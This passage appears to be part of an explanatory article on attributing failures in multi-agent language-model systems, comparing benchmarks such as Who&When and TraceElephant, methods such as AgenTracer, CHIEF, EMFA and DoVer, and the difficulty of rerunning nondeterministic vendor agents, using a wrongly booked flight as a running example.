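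| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company's agent | asks vendor 1 for a flight on 4 March |
| 2 | Vendor 1's agent | asks vendor 2 for a seat on 3 April |
| 3 | Vendor 2's fare agent | reserves a seat on 3 April |
| 4 | Vendor 1's agent | sends the itinerary to the company for approval |
| 5 | Company's agent | approves it without checking the date |
| 6 | Vendor 1's agent | pays for a ticket that nobody can change |

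Correcting step 2 would have led to the right ticket. So would correcting step 5, because vendor 1 could still have changed the date before paying. The decisive error is the earlier of the two, so vendor 1's agent is responsible. But failure became inevitable only at step 5, because the company's agent still had to check the itinerary after step 2. By Chen and colleagues' definition, the company's agent is therefore responsible. The choice of definition could decide who pays for a new ticket. Without the approval, nobody after step 2 would have known the right date, and vendor 1's agent would be responsible under both definitions.

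Each definition also leaves room for argument. Chen and colleagues' formula covers every possible continuation, including one in which vendor 2's agent happens to question the date, but their explanation covers only missed corrections by an agent that was responsible for checking. Somebody therefore has to decide what each agent was responsible for, and when the agents belong to different companies, that is a matter for the contract.

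Zhang and colleagues' definition is harder to apply to a run with two independent mistakes. Suppose vendor 1 gets the date wrong and vendor 2 misspells the passenger's name. If someone corrects only one mistake and the rest of the run stays the same, the ticket is still wrong, so neither mistake is decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by also correcting the later steps, which makes the date the decisive error. Some later papers use the same definition but let the run continue by itself after the correction, so they still have this problem.

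### How experts labelled the failed runs

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. FAMAS, the method that repeats a failed task 20 times, was later tested on these runs by its developers. The tasks are questions that take an AI assistant several steps to answer, such as searching the web and reading files, and they come from two public collections, GAIA and AssistantBench. In 126 runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the task. These runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

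Three experts divided the runs among themselves and labelled each with the responsible agent, the step and the reason, noting whether they were certain. They discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, then reviewed each other's labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. An expert had to visit a website, for example, to find out whether an agent had overlooked something on it.

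The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and disagreed about some of these before the discussion. Often several agents had made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues write that the experts then had to select the most severe ones, and that severity can be subjective. Selecting the most severe mistakes is also not quite the same as selecting the earliest. The definition also depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the experts judged this from the log without running the system again.

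Chen and colleagues measured agreement among annotators on TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The paper also says the annotators divided the runs among themselves in this round, so it is unclear how many runs the figures cover. Even so, the figures suggest that experts with the complete record often disagree about the step, so a method that contradicts a label is not necessarily wrong.

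### A language model reads the log

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the failing step in three simple ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows how often each method was correct when GPT-4o did not know the right answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
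|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving the log | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, probably because GPT-4o could compare all the agents' behavior. None of the methods beat random choice at finding the failing step in the short runs. In the longest Magentic-One runs, which had more than 90 steps, step accuracy was close to zero.

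Knowing the right answer raised the accuracy of reading one step at a time from 15.3% to 25.5% on the short runs. The company with the wrong ticket has this advantage, because it knows which date the employee wanted.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods. GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose an agent, then examined only that agent's steps one at a time. On the Magentic-One runs, the combined method raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, averaged over tests with and without the right answer. It used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 88,000 for reading one step at a time and 17,000 for reading the whole log at once.

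The totals were more reliable than the individual answers. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that failed most often. A company could use such totals to decide which vendor to talk to first, but not to prove who caused a particular wrong ticket.

### Models trained to find the step

A few hundred labelled runs are not enough to train a model for this task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, therefore generated more than 2,000 labelled runs automatically, in two ways:

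- For a failed run, a language model that knew the right answer proposed a small correction to the first step, and the agents continued from there. If they failed again, the model tried the next step instead, and so on until a correction led to success. The corrected step became the label.
- For a successful run, a language model spoiled one step. If the run then failed, the spoiled step became the label.

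They used these runs to train Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Half of the reward depended on naming the right agent and half on how close the named step was to the right one. Being off by one step earned 61% of the step reward, and being off by two earned 14%.

Labels from reruns fit the definition of a decisive error better than expert opinions do. These labels can still be wrong, because agents behave differently from run to run, so one success after a correction may be luck.

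Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, use a much smaller neural network. An embedding model first turns the text of each step and the name of its agent into lists of numbers. The network reads the whole sequence forward and backward and gives each of the *T* steps a score:

score(*t*) = *l*(*t*) + β × Δ(*t*) − γ × (*t* − 1) / (*T* − 1)

Here *l*(*t*) is the network's estimate that step *t* is at fault, and Δ(*t*) measures how sharply the network's representation of the run changes around that step. The last term lowers the scores of later steps, because mistakes that happen early in a run often become visible only later. β and γ are the weights on these two adjustments.

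StepFinder takes 0.61 seconds on a short run, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method based on a language model. Its training data is further removed from real failures than AgenTracer's, because Zhu and colleagues collected some failed runs and then had a language model write many more, including the mistakes and the labels.

SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), learns from failed runs without step labels. It feeds each trajectory to an open-weight language model, whose internal values anyone can inspect, and calculates error scores from those values. This model can differ from the one behind the agents, so SOAP can analyze a proprietary agent if the text of its trajectory is available, but vendors usually don't provide that text.

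### Graphs built from the text

A log lists steps in order of time, but a step may use information from much earlier. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, have a language model reconstruct these connections. With the full record of the travel booking, their method, CHIEF, would work roughly as follows:

1. It divides the run into subtasks, such as reserving a seat and getting approval, and summarizes what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
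2. It draws arrows between subtasks, agents and steps to show where each got its information.
3. It writes a standard for each subtask, for example that the reserved seat must be for 4 March.
4. It works backward through the subtasks, marks those that miss their standard, and looks for suspect agents and steps within them.
5. It removes suspects that only passed on someone else's error. Vendor 2's agent is no longer a suspect, because vendor 1 asked it for 3 April. CHIEF also drops errors that a later step corrected.

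CHIEF's causal arrows come from a language model's interpretation of the text, whereas graphs built from metrics get theirs from statistical tests or known calls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invented arrow can lead to a wrong diagnosis. CHIEF also uses 198 solved tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same collections that supplied the test tasks, though it leaves out the task it is analyzing. A company would have to write comparable examples for its own bookings.

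Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how an error spreads before they choose any suspects. Their method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works backward to find the earlier steps that supplied information to it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error enters, where an agent passes it on and where an agent corrects it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without making progress. Each of the two searches contributes at most two suspects. The language model then judges, without rerunning anything, whether correcting each suspect would have prevented the failure.

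Removing the search for loops lowers step accuracy on the short runs from 50.0% to 33.3%, and removing the analysis of how errors spread lowers it to 13.5%.

### Scores on the same runs

The table compares the methods on Who&When without access to the correct answer to the task. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model that was just given the whole log, come from the AgenTracer paper.

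| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| StepFinder | not reported | 29.6% | not reported | 23.0% |
| AgenTracer | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

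Of these methods, EMFA finds the failing step most accurately, and it does far better than the first methods. But it still picks the wrong step in half of the short runs and two-thirds of the Magentic-One runs.

Some of the differences between methods are tiny. On the Magentic-One runs, EMFA's lead over CHIEF is about two runs out of 58, and AgenTracer's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is one run. On the short runs, Claude Sonnet 4 found slightly more of the failing steps than AgenTracer, without any special training. It also beat StepFinder there, whose developers compared it mainly with GPT-4o. AgenTracer has a clearer advantage in naming the agent at fault.

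The methods' scores also come from different language models, GPT-4o for EMFA and DeepSeek-V3.2 for CHIEF. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer models, EMFA's step accuracy fell to about 40% on the short runs and 25–29% on the others. EMFA's instructions may suit GPT-4o best, so its lead over CHIEF might not hold with another model.

Independent researchers have not confirmed all the scores. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer, FAMAS and two other methods that came without runnable code, but could not match the published results.

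When both methods are given the right answer, FAMAS, which repeats the task, does better than CHIEF on long runs. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, CHIEF found the failing step in 29.3% of the long Magentic-One runs, 12 points less than FAMAS. On the short runs, CHIEF found it in 52.0%, more than twice FAMAS's share. FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens per Magentic-One run, and CHIEF used about 55,000.

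An engineer might accept a short list of possible steps instead of a single one. With settings chosen to do well on all its measures, StepFinder included the failing step among its top three in 60% of the short runs and 30% of the Magentic-One runs. The 60% is only somewhat better than chance, because three random guesses would include the failing step in roughly half of the short runs.

### When part of the record is missing

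All of these methods read what the agents wrote. Who&When records this, but usually not the exact text each agent received. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues recorded both by placing a small program between the agents and their language model to save every request and reply. The table compares these records with what a company normally has for a vendor agent hop.

| Part of the record | Who&When | TraceElephant | Vendor agent hop |
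|---|---|---|---|
| What each agent wrote | yes | yes | only messages to the company |
| What each agent received | no | yes | only messages from the company |
| Reasoning | if the agent wrote it out | if the agent wrote it out | no |
| Tool calls and results | if they appear in the log | yes | no |
| Agents' instructions and tools | disputed | yes | only the public description |

The entry is marked "disputed" because Zhang and colleagues list the agents' instructions and tools as part of the data for the short runs, while Chen and colleagues say that Who&When lacks them.

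Chen and colleagues then withheld two parts of the TraceElephant record to measure how much they matter. The first was the inputs, meaning everything an agent received before it acted. The second was the metadata, which includes the original task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code. In one set of tests, GPT-4o read the record all at once, and in the other, it worked as an agent that could look up individual steps. In both, it was given the correct answer to the task.

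| Available record | Agent, read at once | Step, read at once | Agent, with lookup | Step, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

With lookup, GPT-4o found the right step in 30% of the 220 failures (about 66) when given the full record, and in 17% (about 37) when given outputs alone. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 76%.

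Inputs matter because an output does not show where its content came from. If vendor 2's agent writes "seat reserved for 3 April", an engineer who sees only that message can't tell whether the agent changed the date or used the one vendor 1 requested. The engineer can find out by reading vendor 1's request. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably find the fault from the outputs alone, which also casts some doubt on the benchmark's labels for those cases.

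Agent accuracy fell less, from 66% to 54%, but some of that accuracy may come from naming the agents that usually fail. Agents that browse the web or edit code caused roughly half of the failures in TraceElephant, so a rule that always named that kind of agent might do almost as well as GPT-4o given only the outputs. Most of these papers compare their methods with random choice, which makes the methods' agent accuracy look more impressive than it is.

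A misunderstood request is typically an early mistake, and early mistakes are hard to find even in a complete record. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 52% when the failing step was in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it was in the first third.

The test withheld the same kinds of information for every agent. None of these studies hides the inner steps of just one agent while leaving the rest of the record complete, as happens at a vendor agent hop. The 13-point loss in step accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how much a vendor's secrecy would reduce that accuracy.

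Unlike in the output-only test, the company knows exactly what it sent to vendor 1, but its record is missing whole steps. In the six-step booking, it can see only steps 1, 4 and 5 and the resulting ticket. No method can point to step 2 in a record that does not contain it. The company can tell that the date changed between steps 1 and 4, but not whether vendor 1 or vendor 2 changed it. By Chen and colleagues' definition, however, the failing step is the careless approval at step 5, which the company can find in its own log.

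Researchers could test this situation with TraceElephant's records by deleting everything one agent did except the messages it exchanged with the others, then measuring how often a method still names the right agent. Repeating this for each agent would show which ones a company most needs to keep visible.

### Readable evidence and uncertain labels

An agent log is much easier to interpret than the telemetry of ordinary services because people can read it. A latency of two seconds means little without a baseline, but anyone who knows that the employee asked for 4 March can see that "3 April" is wrong. Methods that read a log once can therefore work from a single failed run, without hundreds of similar bookings or a stable record of normal operation. Some do need training data or solved examples.

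Fault labels for agent runs are less certain than those for services. When researchers deliberately overload a service's processor, they know which service is at fault. In Who&When and TraceElephant, experts judged which step was at fault, and the answer depends partly on the definition they used. A score of 33% on Magentic-One runs therefore measures agreement with a few experts, and the highest score a method could reasonably reach is unknown.

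AgenTracer uses a language model to insert mistakes into some runs, which is closer to fault injection in services. Its collection also includes failed runs labelled by correction. On test runs held back from this collection, AgenTracer found the failing step in 58% of mathematics tasks, 36% of general assistant tasks and 19% of coding tasks without being given the right answers. The labels don't depend on an expert's opinion, but a mistake that a language model inserts may be easier or harder to find than one that agents make themselves.

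Using a single label also assumes that one step caused the failure. Wang and colleagues say they have not tested CHIEF on failures that build up from several small deviations. In the ambiguous 03/04 example, the company's agent made the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition because its step came first, but under Chen and colleagues' definition, vendor 1's agent is responsible if its job includes asking about unclear requests. A more accurate method would not settle that dispute, but the companies could agree in advance who has to check what.

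## Confirming a suspected cause by changing it and running again

All the methods described so far identify only suspected causes. They may rank a service first because its metrics changed most, or name a step because a language model flagged it as a likely error. Even identifying the decisive error depends on what would have happened after a correction, which the experts who labelled Who&When judged from the log. Engineers who control a system can make the correction, run the system again and see whether the failure goes away.

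### Four ways to test a suspect service

In the slow web request, suppose that E received a new release an hour before the delays began, and that the release writes far more to E's disk. The team that runs E can test whether the release is to blame in four ways:

- **Rollback.** The team puts the previous release back into service. If E's response time falls from two seconds to 20 milliseconds, and C and A recover with it, the release is probably the cause.
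- **Copied traffic.** The team runs the old release beside the new one, sends it a copy of every live request and discards its replies. Both releases then handle the same requests at the same time.
- **Fault injection.** On a healthy test system, the team makes E write as much to its disk as the new release does, and checks whether C and A slow down in the same way.
- **Record and replay.** The team saves everything that reached E during the failure and feeds it to E again later, with and without a change.

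A rollback can mislead because it also restarts E, which may clear a memory leak or a full queue regardless of which release is running. The team can check for this by restarting the new release without changing it. Copying traffic to a second version is safe for requests that only read data, but a copied payment request causes a second payment unless that version has its own database and payment system. Fault injection shows that a fault can produce the symptoms, but not that it caused them in this incident.

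Injecting faults is also a good way to rule out suspected causes. Fang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults into Train Ticket, and 84.4% had no measurable effect on users. Many faults that sound plausible are therefore too weak to explain a failure.

Backstitch, the coding agent that repairs broken traces, checks its repairs by replaying the same traffic. This rules out a change in traffic as the reason a trace is now complete.

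Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a comparison that works like a rollback. In the ChainSWE benchmark, coding agents fix several bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the program, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier code. Resetting the code shows how much of the later failure came from the earlier work.

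### Same output or same distribution

A rerun tests a correction only if engineers know what would have happened without it. They often say that this requires a deterministic system, but the word covers two different properties:

- **Exact repeatability:** the same input gives the same output.
- **Statistical repeatability:** the same input gives the same distribution of outputs. Single runs differ, but the share that fail or take longer than a second stays the same.

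Ordinary services often behave differently from one run to the next because timing and load vary. Two threads in C may reach a shared record in either order, or E may be busy with another caller. To replay one execution exactly, a recorder has to save clock readings, random numbers and the order in which the threads ran, as well as the requests.

Most statistical fault localization does not need exact repeatability. Ochiai scores, CIRCA and BARO all compare groups of requests or measurements, so statistical repeatability is enough. Exact repeatability matters when an engineer wants to reproduce one particular failure.

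Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily a replay can diverge from the original run. They used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 states partway through runs and restored five copies of each, all with the same random seed. The copies of a state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

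The saved state lacked the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. All the copies started from the same wrong position, so comparing them with each other could not reveal the mistake. Saving the position too made every copy match the original run. The final score was the same in every case, so the error did not affect the success rate.

### Why the same agent gives different answers

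A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why running a model again on the same input often gives a different output. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model provider's server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference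 can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

The company asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. A server's operator can therefore make answers exactly repeatable by accepting slower runs, but a customer cannot do this from outside, because the batch depends on other customers' requests.

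Agents have further sources of variation:

- **Web content.** In a replay by Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run, because it had received too many.
- **Memory.** Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, model an agent as a system that updates its memory after every step. If vendor 1's agent keeps its memory between tasks, a second attempt at the booking may start with notes from the first.
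- **Timing.** In *ContractBench* (2026), eight tasks caused most of the variation between runs, for example because login tokens expired or a service limited the number of requests. The other 25 gave essentially the same result every time under a simulated clock.
- **Updates.** Vendor 1 may change its agent's model or instructions between two runs. This changes the distribution itself, so the agent loses statistical repeatability as well.

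Changing one step can quickly lead to a different run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test that removed the action a web agent had chosen, so the agent had to choose another. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time.

### Stable totals and unstable tasks

An agent's average score over many tasks varies fairly little between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that the success rate over three complete runs of a benchmark for tool-using agents had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. A difference of that size can hide a small improvement, but the average is still repeatable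 in a statistical sense.

Individual tasks are much less predictable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two models each attempted a set of web-development tasks twice at temperature 0. The pass/fail result differed between the two attempts on 11.5% of tasks for one model and 12.7% for the other.

Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times each, also at temperature 0, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. These systems had originally failed on about nine out of ten tasks, so many of the original successes were probably lucky. A failed run can also succeed by chance when repeated. If 40% of ambiguous dates lead to a wrong ticket, a repeated booking has a 60% chance of succeeding without any correction, and three repetitions have a 22% chance of all succeeding.

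### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose an agent gets 30% of a certain kind of booking wrong, and engineers believe that a correction lowers this to 10%. The number of runs they need of each version is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 allows at most a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For failure rates of 30% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04 = 58.8, or about 60 runs of each version.

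| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | about 60 |
| 30% | 20% | about 290 |
| 3% | 1% | about 760 |

At FAMAS's pace of 105 minutes for 20 runs, the 120 runs for the first row would take about ten hours. Halving the improvement to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a gain of one point takes about 36.

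Engineers can save some runs by starting both versions from the same saved state, which removes any variation that arose before that point.

### Editing a step and continuing the run

In 2025, Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *DoVer*, tested suspected errors in multi-agent runs by correcting them. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model divides a failed run into attempts, each of which begins when the agents make a new plan.
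2. For each attempt, the model names a suspect step and explains what went wrong.
3. It writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent gave another agent.
4. The system restores the state it had saved just before that step, applies the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

DoVer counts a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. If the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little progress, DoVer counts the suspicion as refuted. Many of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the correction.

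| Tasks | Corrected attempts | Successful runs | Confirmed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus, mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported |

The inconclusive cases can still reveal gaps in an agent's abilities. In one, the correction told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

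Luan and colleagues built a more detailed recorder, SymTrace, which saves every request to a language model or tool during a run, together with the reply. To replay the run, SymTrace restarts the agents and gives them the saved replies instead of calling the model or tool. Before giving each reply, it checks that the new request matches the recorded one, and it stops if they differ. When the agents reach the suspect step, SymTrace applies the correction and reconnects them to the live model and tools. The recorded part of the run can therefore be replayed even if the model would not give the same replies again.

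In a test on 536 failures from three agent systems, starting a task again from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, while using SymTrace to replay the recorded part first reproduced it 81% of the time. In most cases, SymTrace could reuse only two or three recorded steps. Where it could reuse nine or more, its advantage was 26 percentage points, compared with 13 overall.

To guide repairs, a language model and a set of rules flagged suspicious steps, such as an action that contradicted the plan. One correction at such a step repaired 20.2% of the failures. One intervention at a random step, without any evidence about what was wrong, repaired 3.7%, and up to three complete reruns repaired 6.9%. The experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of better instructions.

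Some reruns succeeded without repairing anything. In one task, the agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They never found the weather records, but in one rerun they relied on general knowledge and gave 30% as the answer, which counted as correct on the benchmark.

### What happens without the correction

The main DoVer experiments include no unedited reruns from the same steps, so they do not show how many of the successes came from the corrections. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) make this comparison in *MASIF*. For each of seven combinations of agent system and benchmark, they restored 50 failed runs to a point where an agent had made a mistake, then let the agents continue once with the original step and once with a corrected one. The table shows how often the runs then succeeded.

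| System and benchmark | Original step | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| AG2 MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| AG2 MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| AG2 MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Correcting the mistake clearly helped in the first four rows, but the difference in the other three could be due to chance. The GSMPlus row uses the same agent framework and benchmark as DoVer's best result, and 42.1% of its failed runs succeeded when rerun without any correction. Much of DoVer's 49% may therefore come from rerunning alone. The comparison is only approximate, because the two studies used different failed runs, and Huang and colleagues corrected local mistakes that had not necessarily decided the outcome.

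DoVer's rule for confirming a suspected cause is also lenient when agents often recover on their own. If each unedited run had a 42% chance of success, at least two out of three runs would succeed 38% of the time.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated online retailer in which agents pay refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. A language model reads a failed run and replaces one action. The simulator restores the state before that action, and the agent continues five times with the new action and five times with the original. Each score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original, to account for the agent's chance of recovering without the change.

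On 62 failures, the 13 models scored between 32 and 51 percentage points, and no difference between models was statistically reliable. Runs continued from a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time, so counting every success as a repair would have overstated the models' skill.

The chance of recovery can also change between steps. In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. One of five continuations succeeded with the original email, while all five usually succeeded with a corrected one. Another model instead changed a refund at step 42. None of the five continuations succeeded after that change, but three of five did when the agent repeated its original refund. With only five runs each, that difference could easily be luck, but it shows why the comparison has to start from the same step.

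A successful correction does not by itself show which step was responsible for the failure. Canale and Soulis point out that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause. In the six-step booking, correcting step 5 would save the ticket, although the error entered at step 2. To find the decisive error, engineers would have to test the earlier steps as well.

Engineers who change a step and rerun the agent also have to restore external systems, not just the conversation, to their state at that step. If they change vendor 1's request to 4 March after vendor 2 has reserved a seat for 3 April, the agent continues with a request and a reservation for different dates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that a rerun with such a mismatch does not show the total effect of the error.

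### Rerunning a vendor's agent

A company can run these tests on its own agents, but at a vendor agent hop it meets three obstacles:

- **No saved state.** The company cannot return vendor 1's agent to the moment before step 2. It can only send the whole request again. Message logs are not enough, and Ma and colleagues had to collect new failed runs for DoVer because the published logs did not contain the state needed to resume them.
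- **No fixed version.** Vendor 1 or vendor 2 may change its agent during the test. If the company tries the old wording one week and the new wording the next, it cannot tell whether the wording or an update made the difference.
- **Real consequences.** Every run may buy a ticket or send a message. At $300 a ticket, 120 runs would cost $36,000 before refunds.

The company can still test its own side. With a recorder like SymTrace, it can replay the booking up to step 5, give its agent the itinerary that vendor 1 sent, and see whether a new instruction makes the agent notice the date. It can repeat this 60 times without buying a ticket. But if the agent rejects the itinerary, the replay has to stop, because the recording contains no reply from vendor 1 to a rejection.

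The company can test whether the ambiguous date is the cause by using bookings it has to make anyway. It could write the month as a word in half of them, chosen at random, and only in digits in the other half. Both halves would use whatever version the vendors were running at the time, so an update would be unlikely to favor either half. If digits led to a wrong ticket 40% of the time and words never did, about 16 bookings in each half would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting the difference.

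This test would also produce about six wrong tickets, and it would still not show which vendor misreads the date.

### What vendors could offer

Vendors could remove many of these obstacles. A pinned version would keep an agent's model, instructions and tools the same until the customer agreed to a change. A sandbox would run the agent with simulated payments, messages and reservations. Saved checkpoints would let a customer go back to an earlier step, change the message and resume the task from there, without seeing the agent's instructions or reasoning.

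Researchers have already built much of the technology for rerunning agents. ReplayRCA's simulated retailer can repeat refunds and emails as often as needed, and it checks every restored state against the original run. Ma and colleagues added checkpoints to two existing agent frameworks, which they say took considerable engineering effort. Vendors could also use these tools to test their own repairs.

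Pinned versions would help most with statistical comparisons. They would not make single runs identical, because the model would still share its server with other customers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that exact replay may be unavailable for models that run on a provider's servers. The provider could adopt software like that of Thinking Machines, but this would slow its service.

A sandbox is useful only if the agent fails there for the same reasons as in real use. Suppose the ticket was wrong because the flight on 4 March was full and vendor 2's agent silently chose another day. If the sandbox always has free seats, the error will never appear, however many times the company runs the test. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a study of coding agents in environments that researchers can copy and restart, argues that averaging more runs usually cannot remove a systematic error in the replay.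 The company should first check that the sandbox reproduces the failure rate it sees in real bookings.

In a chain, one vendor's sandbox is not enough. To test step 2, vendor 1 would restore its agent and correct the request to 4 March. But the only reply it has recorded from vendor 2 is to a request for 3 April. To get a reply to the corrected request, vendor 1 needs either a sandbox from vendor 2 as well or a real reservation.
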